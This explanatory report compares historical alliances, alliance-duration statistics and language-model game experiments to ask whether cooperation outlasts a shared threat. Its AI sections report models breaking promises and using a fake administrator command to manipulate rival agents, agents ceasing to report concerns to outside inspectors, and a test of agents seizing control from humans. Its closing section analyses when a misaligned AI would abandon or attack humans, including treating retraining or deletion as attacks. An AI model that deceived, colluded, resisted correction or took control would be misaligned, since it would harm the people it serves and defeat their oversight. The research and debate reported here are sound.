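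Outside analysts disagree about how serious this is. Fix and Fiott think a return to the old arrangement is unlikely in the foreseeable future. But Brookings' *How can a 'Europeanized NATO' defend Europe with reduced American support?* (2026) says Europe is broadly on track to replace the conventional forces that the United States will withdraw. Charles Kupchan, a former White House adviser, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* (August 2026) that the alliance is more likely to endure than to collapse. Both views could be right, since an alliance can continue while its strongest member promises less.

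### The five alliances compared

| Alliance | How far aims differed | Could one member have managed alone? | What they agreed about the aftermath | When trust failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkan League | Similar governments with rival claims to territory | No | A partial division, with an arbitrator | By June 1913 | War among the victors that month |
| Nationalists and Communists | Each wanted to rule all of China | No | Nothing about who would rule | By January 1941 | Civil war by mid-1946 |
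| Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union | Opposed political systems | Probably not | Occupation zones and a promise of Polish elections | During 1945 | Cold War, but no direct war |
| Coalition against Napoleon | Rival claims, then a dispute over revolutions | No | A twenty-year guarantee against France, later regular meetings | Winter of 1814–15, and again from 1820 | No major war until 1853 |
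| NATO | Mostly similar after 1991 | Perhaps the United States | A permanent organisation | No complete break, but severe strain in 2026 | Still in existence |

These five cases cannot establish how often alliances survive or which difference between them mattered most. They are famous partly because they collapsed dramatically or lasted unusually long, so they are not a fair sample. Datasets covering many alliances reduce this problem. NATO also had several possible causes of survival at once. Wallander acknowledged that a single surviving alliance provides no variation in outcome. Adding four others from different eras does not hold everything else constant. A case can still count against a simple explanation by showing that a supposed cause of survival is insufficient, because an alliance had it and collapsed, or unnecessary, because an alliance survived without it.

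Institutions alone do not keep an alliance together. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in eastern Europe, had a joint military command too, but it dissolved in 1991. Wallander's theory is consistent with this if the pact had the wrong kind of assets, but to test that, someone would have to judge the assets without knowing that the pact dissolved. The foreign ministers of the powers that defeated Germany also kept meeting regularly after 1945, but the Cold War still began. Allies who expect to stay together may be more willing to build institutions, which would make institutions look more effective than they are.

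A continuing threat is not enough to hold an alliance together either, as China in 1941 shows. Whether an alliance needs one to survive depends on what counts as a threat. NATO had no clear enemy in Europe for two decades, but some American officials worried about even a small chance that Russia would become dangerous again. If such a remote danger counts, a threat can explain almost any surviving alliance. The explanation fits the Anglo-American alliance better, because the Soviet Union was an obvious replacement threat by the late 1940s.

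A dominant member could hold an alliance together by protecting the others and stopping them from fighting each other. Wallander doubted that American power explained the survival of European institutions in general, because the European Union had adapted well in the 1990s while the United States was at best indifferent to it. But this does not show that NATO could have managed without American support. The coalition against Napoleon is better evidence that a dominant member is not essential, since none of its members could dictate to the rest. The Warsaw Pact collapsed even though it had a dominant member.

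Mearsheimer wrote in 2010 that nobody could know whether Europe needed American protection until the United States had withdrawn completely and NATO had disbanded. The present reductions fall far short of that. Even a complete withdrawal would now be an imperfect test, because the Russian threat would give Europeans another reason to stay united.

Similar values may also have helped. Mearsheimer thought that the triumph of liberal democracy made it easier for Europe and the United States to work together after the Cold War, though he considered American power more important. But the members of the Balkan League shared a religion and a form of government and still fought each other over land. NATO's members did not always share values, since Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance. Greece and Turkey, both members, fought over Cyprus in 1974, although Wallander credits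 NATO with helping to keep their disputes from becoming a full-scale war.

The Chinese parties and the allies against Germany are the closest comparisons for agents with different values, because their members disagreed about how people should live and who should rule them. Both partnerships ended in hostility. The coalition against Napoleon did better, but its governments were all monarchies that feared another French war. Austria, Prussia and Russia, which agreed most about revolution, stayed close after Britain distanced itself.

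## Statistics on how long alliances last

Political scientists have compiled lists of every alliance treaty they can find and recorded when and how each one ended. Much of the recent research uses the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset. Version 5.1 covers agreements signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the QoG Institute, a Swedish research centre.

ATOP counts an agreement as an alliance if at least two independent states sign it and promise to help each other in a military conflict, stay neutral, refrain from attacking each other, or consult in a crisis. This excludes partners without a treaty and groups that are not states, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists.

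### How an alliance ends

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances that pairs of countries formed between 1816 and 1989, and tracked them through 2001. They excluded multilateral alliances, such as NATO, and treaties that promise only non-aggression.

ATOP's researchers decide when an alliance ended by looking first at what the governments said. Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78, but the two governments reaffirmed their pact afterwards, so the researchers count the alliance as continuing. If the governments said nothing, the researchers treat the alliance as ended when a fixed term runs out without renewal, a member clearly violates a major promise, the members break off diplomatic relations, or they sign a new treaty that replaces or contradicts the old one.

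| How the alliance ended | Number | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| It expired on schedule ("fulfilment") | 47 | 7.9 years |
| An outside power ended a member's independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| A member violated it or withdrew early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It was still in force in 2001, or the members had renewed the same obligations | 44 | – |

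Alliances that expired on schedule had the shortest lives, so a short alliance was not necessarily broken. The category of fulfilled alliances is also ambiguous, because it includes both those that achieved their purpose and those whose members lost interest but waited for the term to run out. If a threat ended and the allies parted on the agreed date, their alliance is counted as fulfilled.

### Whether allies fight when called on

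Other researchers look only at alliances tested by war. Two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured their commitments about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds and colleagues, 2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in specific circumstances, such as an attack by a particular country. It compared each ally's behaviour with what that ally had promised, and found that allies honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time in the period up to the Second World War. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) also found a rate of about 75%.

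Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that allies honoured only 50% of their commitments in war, and 41% of those made in defence pacts. Figures in Storm (2023), *Measuring alliance reliability*, imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 defence pact commitments before 1945 but only 6 of 43 afterwards.

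Storm, who wrote the report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, doubts that allies became so much less reliable. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, an alliance is tested only when a war between states causes at least 500 battle deaths, and an ally passes only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people. Weapons, bases and political support do not count. By this standard, the United States failed all five of its tests between 1945 and 2003. Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

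The alliances tested by war are also unusual, because an alliance that everyone believes in may deter attack and never be tested, while one that people doubt is more likely to be attacked. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active afterwards. Rates based on tested alliances show how allies behaved after deterrence had failed, so they may be a poor guide to alliances in general.

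### What makes alliances end early

*Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett 1997) compares four theories using data on 207 alliances. It estimates the hazard rate, the risk that an alliance still in force will end in the next period, and tests what raises or lowers it.

One of the theories treats an alliance as a way for countries to pool their strength against an enemy, much as the common-enemy effect would suggest. It did badly, with some support for one of its hypotheses but a significant effect for another variable in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Theories based on domestic politics, and on deals in which a weaker state gives up some independence for protection, did better. Bennett found no sign that alliances become sturdier as their institutions mature. Alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, which fits poorly with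 Wallander's explanation of NATO's survival, although an alliance's age is a crude measure of how developed its institutions are.

Bennett identified threatening countries by their past military disputes with an ally. Leeds and Savun objected to this because alliances deter disputes, so an absence of disputes may mean that the alliance is working. They instead listed each ally's neighbours and the major powers, removed those that were its allies or had similar foreign policies, and added up the power of the rest, using an index of each country's share of world power. Suppose a country's potential enemies hold 20% of world power when it signs a treaty. If one later becomes friendly and the total falls to 12%, the threat has fallen by 40%. Leeds and Savun recorded a decrease if the threat to either ally had fallen by more than 30% since the alliance formed.

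The table shows how much each change or feature raised or lowered the risk of an alliance ending early, calculated from Leeds and Savun's estimates. "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change or feature | Any early ending | Violation or withdrawal | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to a member fell by more than 30% | +62% | +37% (n.s.) | +67% (n.s.) |
| A member's power changed by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | +30% (n.s.) |
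| A member's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (n.s.) |
| A member formed a new alliance with an outsider | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| Each member that was a democracy | −43% | −55% | −12% (n.s.) |
| One major power and one minor power | −54% | −59% | −46% |
| Treaty also covered non-military cooperation | −32% | −62% | +50% (n.s.) |
| Each step up in peacetime military coordination | +72% | +102% | +20% (n.s.) |

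A fall in threat made an early ending more likely, as the common-enemy hypothesis predicts, but the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 14% to one of about 130%. Leeds and Savun tried cut-offs between 10% and 50%, and the effect had the same direction at each, but it was statistically significant only at the 30% cut-off they chose, where the estimate was most precise. They attributed this to a noisy measure of threat, which is plausible. The abstract of the published article, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), lists changes in power, political institutions and outside alliances as reasons for abrogation, but does not mention threat.

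The estimates also leave out any effect of threat on the 47 alliances that expired on schedule. Leeds and Savun analysed those endings separately and again found that a fall in threat was not a significant predictor, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 47 cases.

The evidence on power is firmer. The effect held at every cut-off the researchers tried, from 5% to 30%, and was especially large for violations. They expected changes in either direction to cause trouble, because a weakened ally is less useful and a strengthened one needs less help. Their measure combines the two, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from allies that grew stronger.

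A change in political institutions is probably the closest these data come to a change in an ally's values. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* uses a more direct measure, a change in the groups that support the government, to study alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Such changes were associated with early abrogation in non-democracies but not in democracies. An alliance can therefore end because one ally's goals have changed, whether or not the shared threat remains.

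Joint military institutions were associated with more violations, the opposite of what Leeds and Savun had expected. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that ambitious plans may collapse before they take effect. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed to integrate their armed forces completely and soon fell out over how to do it. Countries may also insist on joint planning when they already distrust each other. Treaties that covered trade or other non-military matters were violated less often, as the models of trade between allies predict, but this may be because friendlier countries are more likely to sign them.

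### Promises not to attack

After a victory, allies may need a promise not to attack each other more than a promise of help. Mattes and Vonnahme (2010) studied 75 non-aggression pacts between states with a realistic chance of fighting. They found that a pact made military conflict less likely, but its influence weakened over time. They attributed the reduction in conflict to states' concern for their reputation, whereas the players in the Munich experiments were anonymous and had no reputation to protect.

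Later researchers have questioned whether the pacts cause the peace. Lupu and Poast (2016) argue that governments sign them when a rivalry is already over, to convince other countries that it has ended. In that case, peace would follow many pacts even if the promises had no effect. Other studies have found that pacts make no difference, or that conflict is more common after them. Some of the disagreement comes from the data, which mix pacts between wary rivals with friendship treaties between states that had no quarrel.

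Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* describes a study by Schultz and Jones, who found that states violated simple non-aggression pacts more often than treaties that settled a border. This suggests that allies may do better to settle potential disputes than to promise not to fight. However, states may find it easier to sign border treaties when the dispute is already losing importance.

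### Why threat and survival are hard to separate

States choose allies partly in response to threats, so threatened and unthreatened alliances also differ in other ways. A severe threat may bring together countries with little in common, whose alliance would have been fragile anyway. Severe threats also have more room to decline than mild ones.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 alliances are between friendly countries that face mild threats, and each has a 2% chance of ending in any year. Another 100 are between countries with little in common that face severe threats, and each has an 8% chance. The threat later falls for 25 alliances in the first group and 75 in the second, but this doesn't change any alliance's chance of ending. Alliances whose threat fell would still end at a rate of 6.5% a year, compared with 3.5% for the rest. A researcher who couldn't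 tell the two groups apart would conclude that a fall in threat raises the risk by 86%, which is more than Leeds and Savun's estimate.

Leeds and Savun tested for hidden differences between alliances and found none. But the usual form of that test assumes that any such differences are unrelated to changes in threat, and that assumption is in doubt here.

A country's decision to change partners may also cause the measured threat to fall, rather than the reverse. Leeds and Savun assume that a country's allies do not threaten it, so if a country changes sides and signs a treaty with its old enemy, the measured threat falls only because of that decision. They recorded new outside alliances separately, but only in the year a member signed one, so this solves only part of the problem.

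Leeds and Savun compared each alliance's later circumstances with those at its start, which is better than comparing countries that face high threats with countries that face low ones. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* addresses the problem of untested alliances by jointly modelling which disputes begin and which escalate, from 1816 to 2000. An ally that looks unreliable should encourage challengers to start disputes, but it should also make their targets more willing to back down. Looking only at disputes that became wars would therefore be misleading.

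Leeds and Savun, among others, had found that democracies were more reliable allies than other states. Nieman and Gibler's *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (2023), which studied alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001, found that this was because democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where allies rarely have to act on their promises. Once the model accounted for how dangerous a country's surroundings were, democracies were no more reliable than other states.

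They also found that allies were more likely to abandon their commitments in dangerous surroundings. This need not contradict Leeds and Savun, who measured a fall in threat rather than its level. Danger gives countries a reason to form an alliance, but it also raises the chance that one will have to fight for the other.

A cleaner test would use threats that ended for reasons unrelated to the alliances against them, such as an enemy's internal collapse. Researchers could compare treaties aimed at that enemy with treaties of the same age aimed at other enemies. The data are limited, since only 90 of Leeds and Savun's 304 treaties name an enemy.

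### How much depends on the original threat

None of these studies tracks the original threat on its own. Leeds and Savun's measure adds together all of a country's likely enemies, so it may not fall if one enemy disappears while another grows stronger. An alliance that survives by finding a new enemy would not count as having outlived its threat.

Taken at face value, their estimate implies a moderate effect. Alliances in their sample ended early at a rate of a little under 5% a year. At 5%, about 60% would avoid an early ending for ten years. If a fall in threat raised the rate by 62%, to 8.1%, about 43% would do so. By the same calculation, a change in a member's power would reduce the figure to about 37%. Many alliances would therefore outlast a substantial fall in threat by a decade, and many others would break up early even without one. The complete disappearance of a threat might have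 a larger effect than a 30% fall.

The alliances that have lasted longest are the hardest to explain by the threat that first united them. According to the think tank Defense Priorities, alliances that other states formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while America's post-war alliances have lasted more than 40. The United States expanded its Cold War alliances after the Soviet collapse. But these alliances all share one powerful member, so their survival is closer to one case than to many independent ones.

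## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can expose AI agents to a shared threat, remove it and repeat the test hundreds of times, which is impossible with states or survivors of a war. Most of the agents in these experiments are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and then trained to follow instructions. The researcher describes a game in a written prompt, and the model responds with a move.

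An agent might cooperate against a shared enemy because it has worked out that cooperating benefits it, because it is imitating the people in its training text, who often rally against enemies, or because it is following instructions in its prompt. The reason affects what the agent does once the threat ends. An agent that reasons strategically should stop cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it. An imitator would do whatever people usually do after a threat ends, and an obedient agent should continue cooperating until its instructions change.

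### Rival teams and the goals they receive

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether combining repeated play with competition between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone, as Efferson and colleagues had found in simulations of human evolution. Tonini and Galke used three small open models and ran each condition five times. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the moves had neutral names and either player could leave a match early. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

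| | No teams | Two teams, matches against rivals only | Two teams, matches against rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Highest personal score | Highest group score | Highest group and personal score |
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the last condition, mainly with their teammates. But the prompts gave the agents new goals as well as rivals. Under the rules in the prompt, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that wants points for its team should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, because this raises their joint score from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Telling agents to care about the group's score thus weakens or removes the dilemma between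 teammates, even without a rival team. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to compare these teams with one that has the same goal but no opponent.

The middle column is also a poor comparison, because agents in that condition never met a teammate with whom they could cooperate.

The results for first moves have a similar problem. Although the prompt hid the opponent's identity in the first round of each match, Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated 39% and 43% of the time in the last condition, compared with between 26% and 29% in the other two. This may not show a general willingness to cooperate with strangers, because two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, which made cooperating with an unknown player a safer choice than it was against rivals only.

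Cogito, which treated rivals and teammates almost alike, did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically. The rivalry lasted until the end of every tournament, so the experiment did not test cooperation after a threat has ended.

### Allies who must become rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng et al., 2025) explains that players need coalitions to make progress, but they negotiate in private and their agreements aren't binding. Since only one player can win, allies eventually become obstacles to each other.

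In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy and tracked the promises that four of the models made over eight games each. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, 19% to 49% of their promises not to attack, and 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Promises of neutrality are easy to keep, whereas supporting an ally takes a unit away from the player's own plans. The models broke promises especially often to their neighbours, who are the natural allies early in the game and the main competitors later.

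Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes. Another language model classified each promise as kept or broken, and it counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise. Many of the models handled support orders badly, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders as invalid.

As a model gained supply centres, it increasingly rated the other players as enemies, while their ratings of it stayed closer to neutral. The model therefore seems to have turned against the other players faster than they turned against it. These ratings describe pairs of players, so they cannot show whether the weaker players formed a coalition against the leader, or whether such a coalition would have lasted once the leader declined.

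Duffy and colleagues created a position in the game Diplomacy in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command made to look as if it came from the game's administrator shifted attitudes the most. An enemy that can talk to a coalition's members may therefore be able to weaken the coalition without offering them anything. But the powers facing Turkey were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, which may be unusually easy to fool.

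In another game, the model Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that a weaker model playing Italy pull back its armies. Italy complied fully, but France invaded it less than two game years later. When Kimi-K2 played Turkey against a stronger model, o3, it gave up territory it could have defended. This fits the idea that an agent keeps its word only to partners that are too dangerous to betray, although these are just two games.

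It is hard to treat any of this as a natural tendency of the models, because the standard instructions told each player to achieve "world domination" and to "expand aggressively". A player that obeys those instructions has to betray its allies at some point. Prompts also strongly affected how the models played. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote them to encourage attacks, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept a unit in place fell from 59% to 24%.

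### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five commercial models the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues had designed for people. Players who miss a joint target may lose whatever they have kept. In the main version, six copies of the same model played together. A fair share was again 20 of each player's 40 units, and contributing it leaves a player better off on average only if the risk of loss is above 50%.

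The researchers varied the risk from zero to certainty. They also tried a more neutral prompt, which told each agent that only its own final payment mattered. The table gives the average number of units each agent contributed.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% or 90% risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
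| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid about as much to prevent a disaster that could not happen as to prevent one that was almost certain. Human groups had responded to the level of risk, and none reached the target when it was 10%. Adding a selfish goal and neutral wording to the prompt changed what the models paid at zero risk. Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the change came mostly from stating the goal. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk, as a player maximising its average payoff would. Claude and Gemini still paid in full at 10%,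 which strong aversion to risk could explain.

These results suggest that any test of lasting cooperation could give a false positive. Agents might keep contributing after researchers remove the threat because it never influenced their contributions.

Some models also kept contributing within a game after the danger had passed. In one version, five programmed partners contributed everything they could, so the group soon reached its target. Grok 4.20 then contributed another 16 units on average, and Qwen3-235B another 8. The game did not display the running total, so the models may have added it up wrongly.

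When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk. Under the ordinary prompt, however, they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Evidently, a model can reason strategically without its choices depending on that reasoning.

Groups that mixed models were fragile. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round. The Gemini copies contributed exactly their share, so one missing contribution left the group short. Groups that contributed more than the target required could still reach it.

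### An attack that stops

The experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to removing a threat midway. Agents in two or three teams with meaningless names first spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Chen then showed them a scripted continuation in which another team excluded, blamed and robbed theirs for five rounds, followed by three quiet rounds.

Across 15 OpenAI models, the attack had no general effect on how much agents favoured their own team. It increased GPT-4o's favouritism by 2.4 points out of 10 and reduced GPT-5.1's by 2 points. Most models did not become more loyal to their team in response to the attack, so there was little extra solidarity that could have outlasted it.

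The attack had a clearer effect on whether agents stayed. With only two teams, leaving would have meant joining the attackers, and almost no agent said it would leave. Chen added a neutral third team and let agents leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points. All the agents based on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra did so, as did between 30% and 72% of those based on several other models. Agents based on some of these models had never said earlier that they would leave. Between 82% and 100% of the leavers chose the neutral team. When nobody was attacking, almost no agents gave up points to leave.

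When attacked, GPT-6 Astra's agents rated their attachment to their own team much higher, but they all left when they had somewhere else to go. Apparent loyalty against a common enemy may therefore just reflect a lack of alternatives. Wartime allies who accept a separate peace with the enemy behave in much the same way.

Betrayal by teammates did more lasting damage. In another version, two members of an agent's own team targeted it while the rest went along. The agent's stated attachment to the team turned negative on every model and was still negative three quiet rounds later. Apologies and repayment helped, but a public reprimand from the rest of the team usually helped most. When the victim later divided points, it still gave the two culprits almost nothing.

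These grievances lasted partly because the prompt still contained a record of earlier rounds. A developer can delete an agent's record of a betrayal, whereas a person cannot decide to forget one. How long cooperation or hostility lasts among such agents may therefore depend on how developers manage their memory. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines whether AI agents that have learned to collude keep colluding after the reward for it stops or one of them is replaced. It also tests the effect of removing parts of the agents' memory.

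Chen also gave agents false histories of the teams' behaviour to find out why they favoured their own team. Agents favoured their own team strongly if the history showed each team favouring itself, and hardly at all if it showed everyone sharing equally. If it showed their own team being generous to the other, they favoured the other team. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed. If that is right, allies with a long record of cooperation might keep cooperating after their enemy has gone, because they would be conforming to that record.

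Claude Opus 5.5 conformed selectively, copying its team's generosity to outsiders but hardly any of its favouritism towards its own side. In the weaker models, the size of the effects changed considerably with the wording of the prompt.

### Training agents to work as a team

Most of these experiments kept the models the same and changed their situation. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead trained copies of one model to work as a company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same reward, based on the whole company's result. The researchers saved the model at ten points during training and tested each version in games it had not trained on.

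In one test, eight agents played a stag hunt over three rounds. Each agent could take a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a hunt that needed at least six participants. Agents chose the hunt 98% of the time early in training, but only 56% of the time by the end. Successful hunts per game fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

In their written reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that others would not join, but they did not become more selfish. In one game, four agents had joined the first hunt, and another agent reasoned that two more were unlikely to change their minds. That is a sensible response to a failed hunt, but it makes the next one more likely to fail. Although the training had rewarded agents for their team's success, they became less willing to rely on each other.

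Agents cooperated much more steadily when they could punish each other, contributing 94% to 97% of their tokens to a common fund throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered to about half. In the later versions, nobody contributed in the last round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at the peak.

The share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team also fell, from 56% at first to about 2%, before rising again to between 10% and 12%. Agents kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. A fund that would have benefited both teams never received more than 1%, so a drop in hostility does not necessarily lead to cooperation.

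The test closest to a shared natural danger involved eight agents who were running out of air. Six could survive until rescue if two left, which meant almost certain death for those two. In all 270 runs with the first nine versions of the model, enough agents left in time, and with the later versions fewer left unnecessarily. But in 2 of the 30 runs with the final version, everyone knew about the danger and the crew drew lots, but the result wasn't binding. Most of the agents chosen refused to go, nobody volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

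Training as a team may also affect how agents deal with outsiders. Zarov and colleagues gave agents the chance to take control away from a human committee, and none did in 300 runs. Early in training, the agents reported a concern to an independent inspector or the committee in every run. By the third saved version, that share had fallen to 7% or less, and it stayed there in later versions. One possible reason is that training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the organisation.

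All of these results come from a single model, trained once. There was no comparison model trained on individual rewards, so the results cannot show that the shared reward caused the changes.

### How much depends on the model

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. Their scores in coordination games were fairly similar, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8% to 57% among Google's models.

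The most capable models played only programmed opponents, while many of the smaller ones also played each other. The gap between the highest and lowest rates may therefore reflect differences between opponents as well as between models. Even so, an experiment on one or two models is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because players can no longer be punished for holding back. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Gemini's behaviour fits the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates only while others can still respond. In an alliance that knew exactly when its threat would end, these two models might look equally reliable until just before that point.

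Neither closely resembles people, who typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Li and colleagues also found that language models used different negotiating tactics from human Diplomacy players, and that further training on human games brought them closer. Learning from human text does not by itself make models behave as people would.

AI agents do not always cooperate, even when told to pursue a shared goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a test in which agents were prompted to maximise the group's revenue and could help one another at no disadvantage to themselves. Some models still withheld or delayed help. The best reached about 80% of the maximum performance, while others stayed below 20%.

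Agents that reason better may be less cooperative when their incentives favour holding back. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length before answering tended to cooperate less in games about a common good. In an example from *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents had to cooperate in a stag hunt, but one was secretly programmed to promise cooperation and then defect. After the first betrayal, an honest agent correctly concluded that the hunt would probably fail again and decided not to join.

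In many of these experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so the agents differed mainly in what the prompt told them to want or to be. Even a label in the prompt can influence whom an agent treats as an opponent. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a GPT model whose prompt said it was a Gemma model proposed voting out a supposed member of the GPT faction. A new prompt could replace an identity assigned this way, which makes it a weak substitute for the agent having values of its own.

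A better test would use models trained towards different goals. Researchers would expose them to a shared threat, remove it partway through without changing the models' instructions, and compare them with similar models that had never faced a threat.

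## Arguments about humans and AI systems facing a shared threat

Nobody has yet seen a capable AI system with its own goals decide whether to keep cooperating with humans after a shared danger had passed, so arguments about what it would do rest on game theory and historical comparison. They mostly concern misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want. To say that such a system "wants" something means only that it behaves as if pursuing a goal, so the arguments do not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

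Humans and an AI system can face a danger together, or humans can be the danger that rival AI systems consider joining forces against.

### Why an AI system might side with humans

Suppose a hostile group plans to attack the data centres that run an AI system, along with the cities around them. The system can track the group's plans, but it needs people to guard buildings and repair power lines. If the defence works only if both contribute, the situation is a stag hunt. An AI system that didn't care about people would still have a reason to defend them, as long as it expected them to do their part.

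The safety of this alliance depends partly on the threat. Unlike a solar storm, hostile people could offer the AI system electricity and protection if it changed sides, and a rival AI system could offer it a share of whatever the two took from humans. Humans might also abandon the alliance by agreeing to shut down their own AI system in exchange for peace.

### When the AI system can manage alone

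One reply is that the system has this reason to cooperate only while it needs human help. Once robots can guard the buildings and repair the power lines, human help adds nothing. AI abilities can improve quickly, so this could happen while the danger is still greatest.

Mohseni (2026) formalizes this reply in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, and the system produces less without human labour and infrastructure. AI also lets humans produce more from the same resources. If they can produce five times as much, they need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI.

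Suppose the system places no value on people, and a fifth of the resources is also enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going. If humans get that fifth, the system can produce 80% of what it could with all the resources and full human support. It gains from keeping humans around only if it would produce less than 80% without them. A system that could produce 50% alone would gain a lot from a deal, but one that could produce 90% would gain nothing. Greater capability alone does not change this comparison, because it raises output with and without humans in the same proportion.

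Humans can also get a share of the resources by being able to do damage. In the same example, a fully independent system could still leave humans a fifth of the resources if a breakdown in relations would reduce its output by more than a fifth of the maximum. Being able to destroy 30 units of output is enough when the maximum is 100, but not when it grows to 1,000, because the same damage is then only 3%.

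Humans are more useful to AI systems while they are helping to fend off a shared threat. Once the threat ends, they can bargain only with what they can supply or destroy in peacetime. The two sides may still avoid a war, but Mohseni points out that peace does not guarantee that humans benefit. Suppose humans would have 60 units in a world without AI and 20 after a fight. They would do better to accept 25 than to fight, but they would still be much worse off than if nobody had built the AI system.

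If humans have no such leverage and the system sets the terms alone, their welfare depends on how much the system cares about them. Suppose human welfare is measured on a scale that cannot exceed 1. The model's formulas imply that, to leave people as well off as before, a system able to produce 10 units towards its own goal must give human welfare about 84% of the weight in its decisions. A system able to produce 1,000 units must give it 99.8%. These percentages depend on the units chosen, and the result assumes that the system always wants more resources.

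Mohseni also cites the writer Matthew Barnett's opposing view that an AI system with no need for humans has less reason to harm them, too. Some supporters of trade with AI add that each generation of AI systems will expect newer ones to overtake it, so it might respect weaker owners' property to preserve a rule that will later protect its own. This is plausible if many systems of similar strength depend on the same courts, but less so if one system can ignore them.

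### Conflict without a third party

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use a model with no shared enemy to ask whether humans and AI systems would attack each other. They consider systems that humans cannot reliably control but that would still run a serious risk by going to war. Under current law, an AI system is property, so the company that owns it may delete it or retrain it to have different goals. Either would prevent the system from achieving what it wants, so Salib and Goldstein count both as attacks.

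| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI system, 0 for humans |
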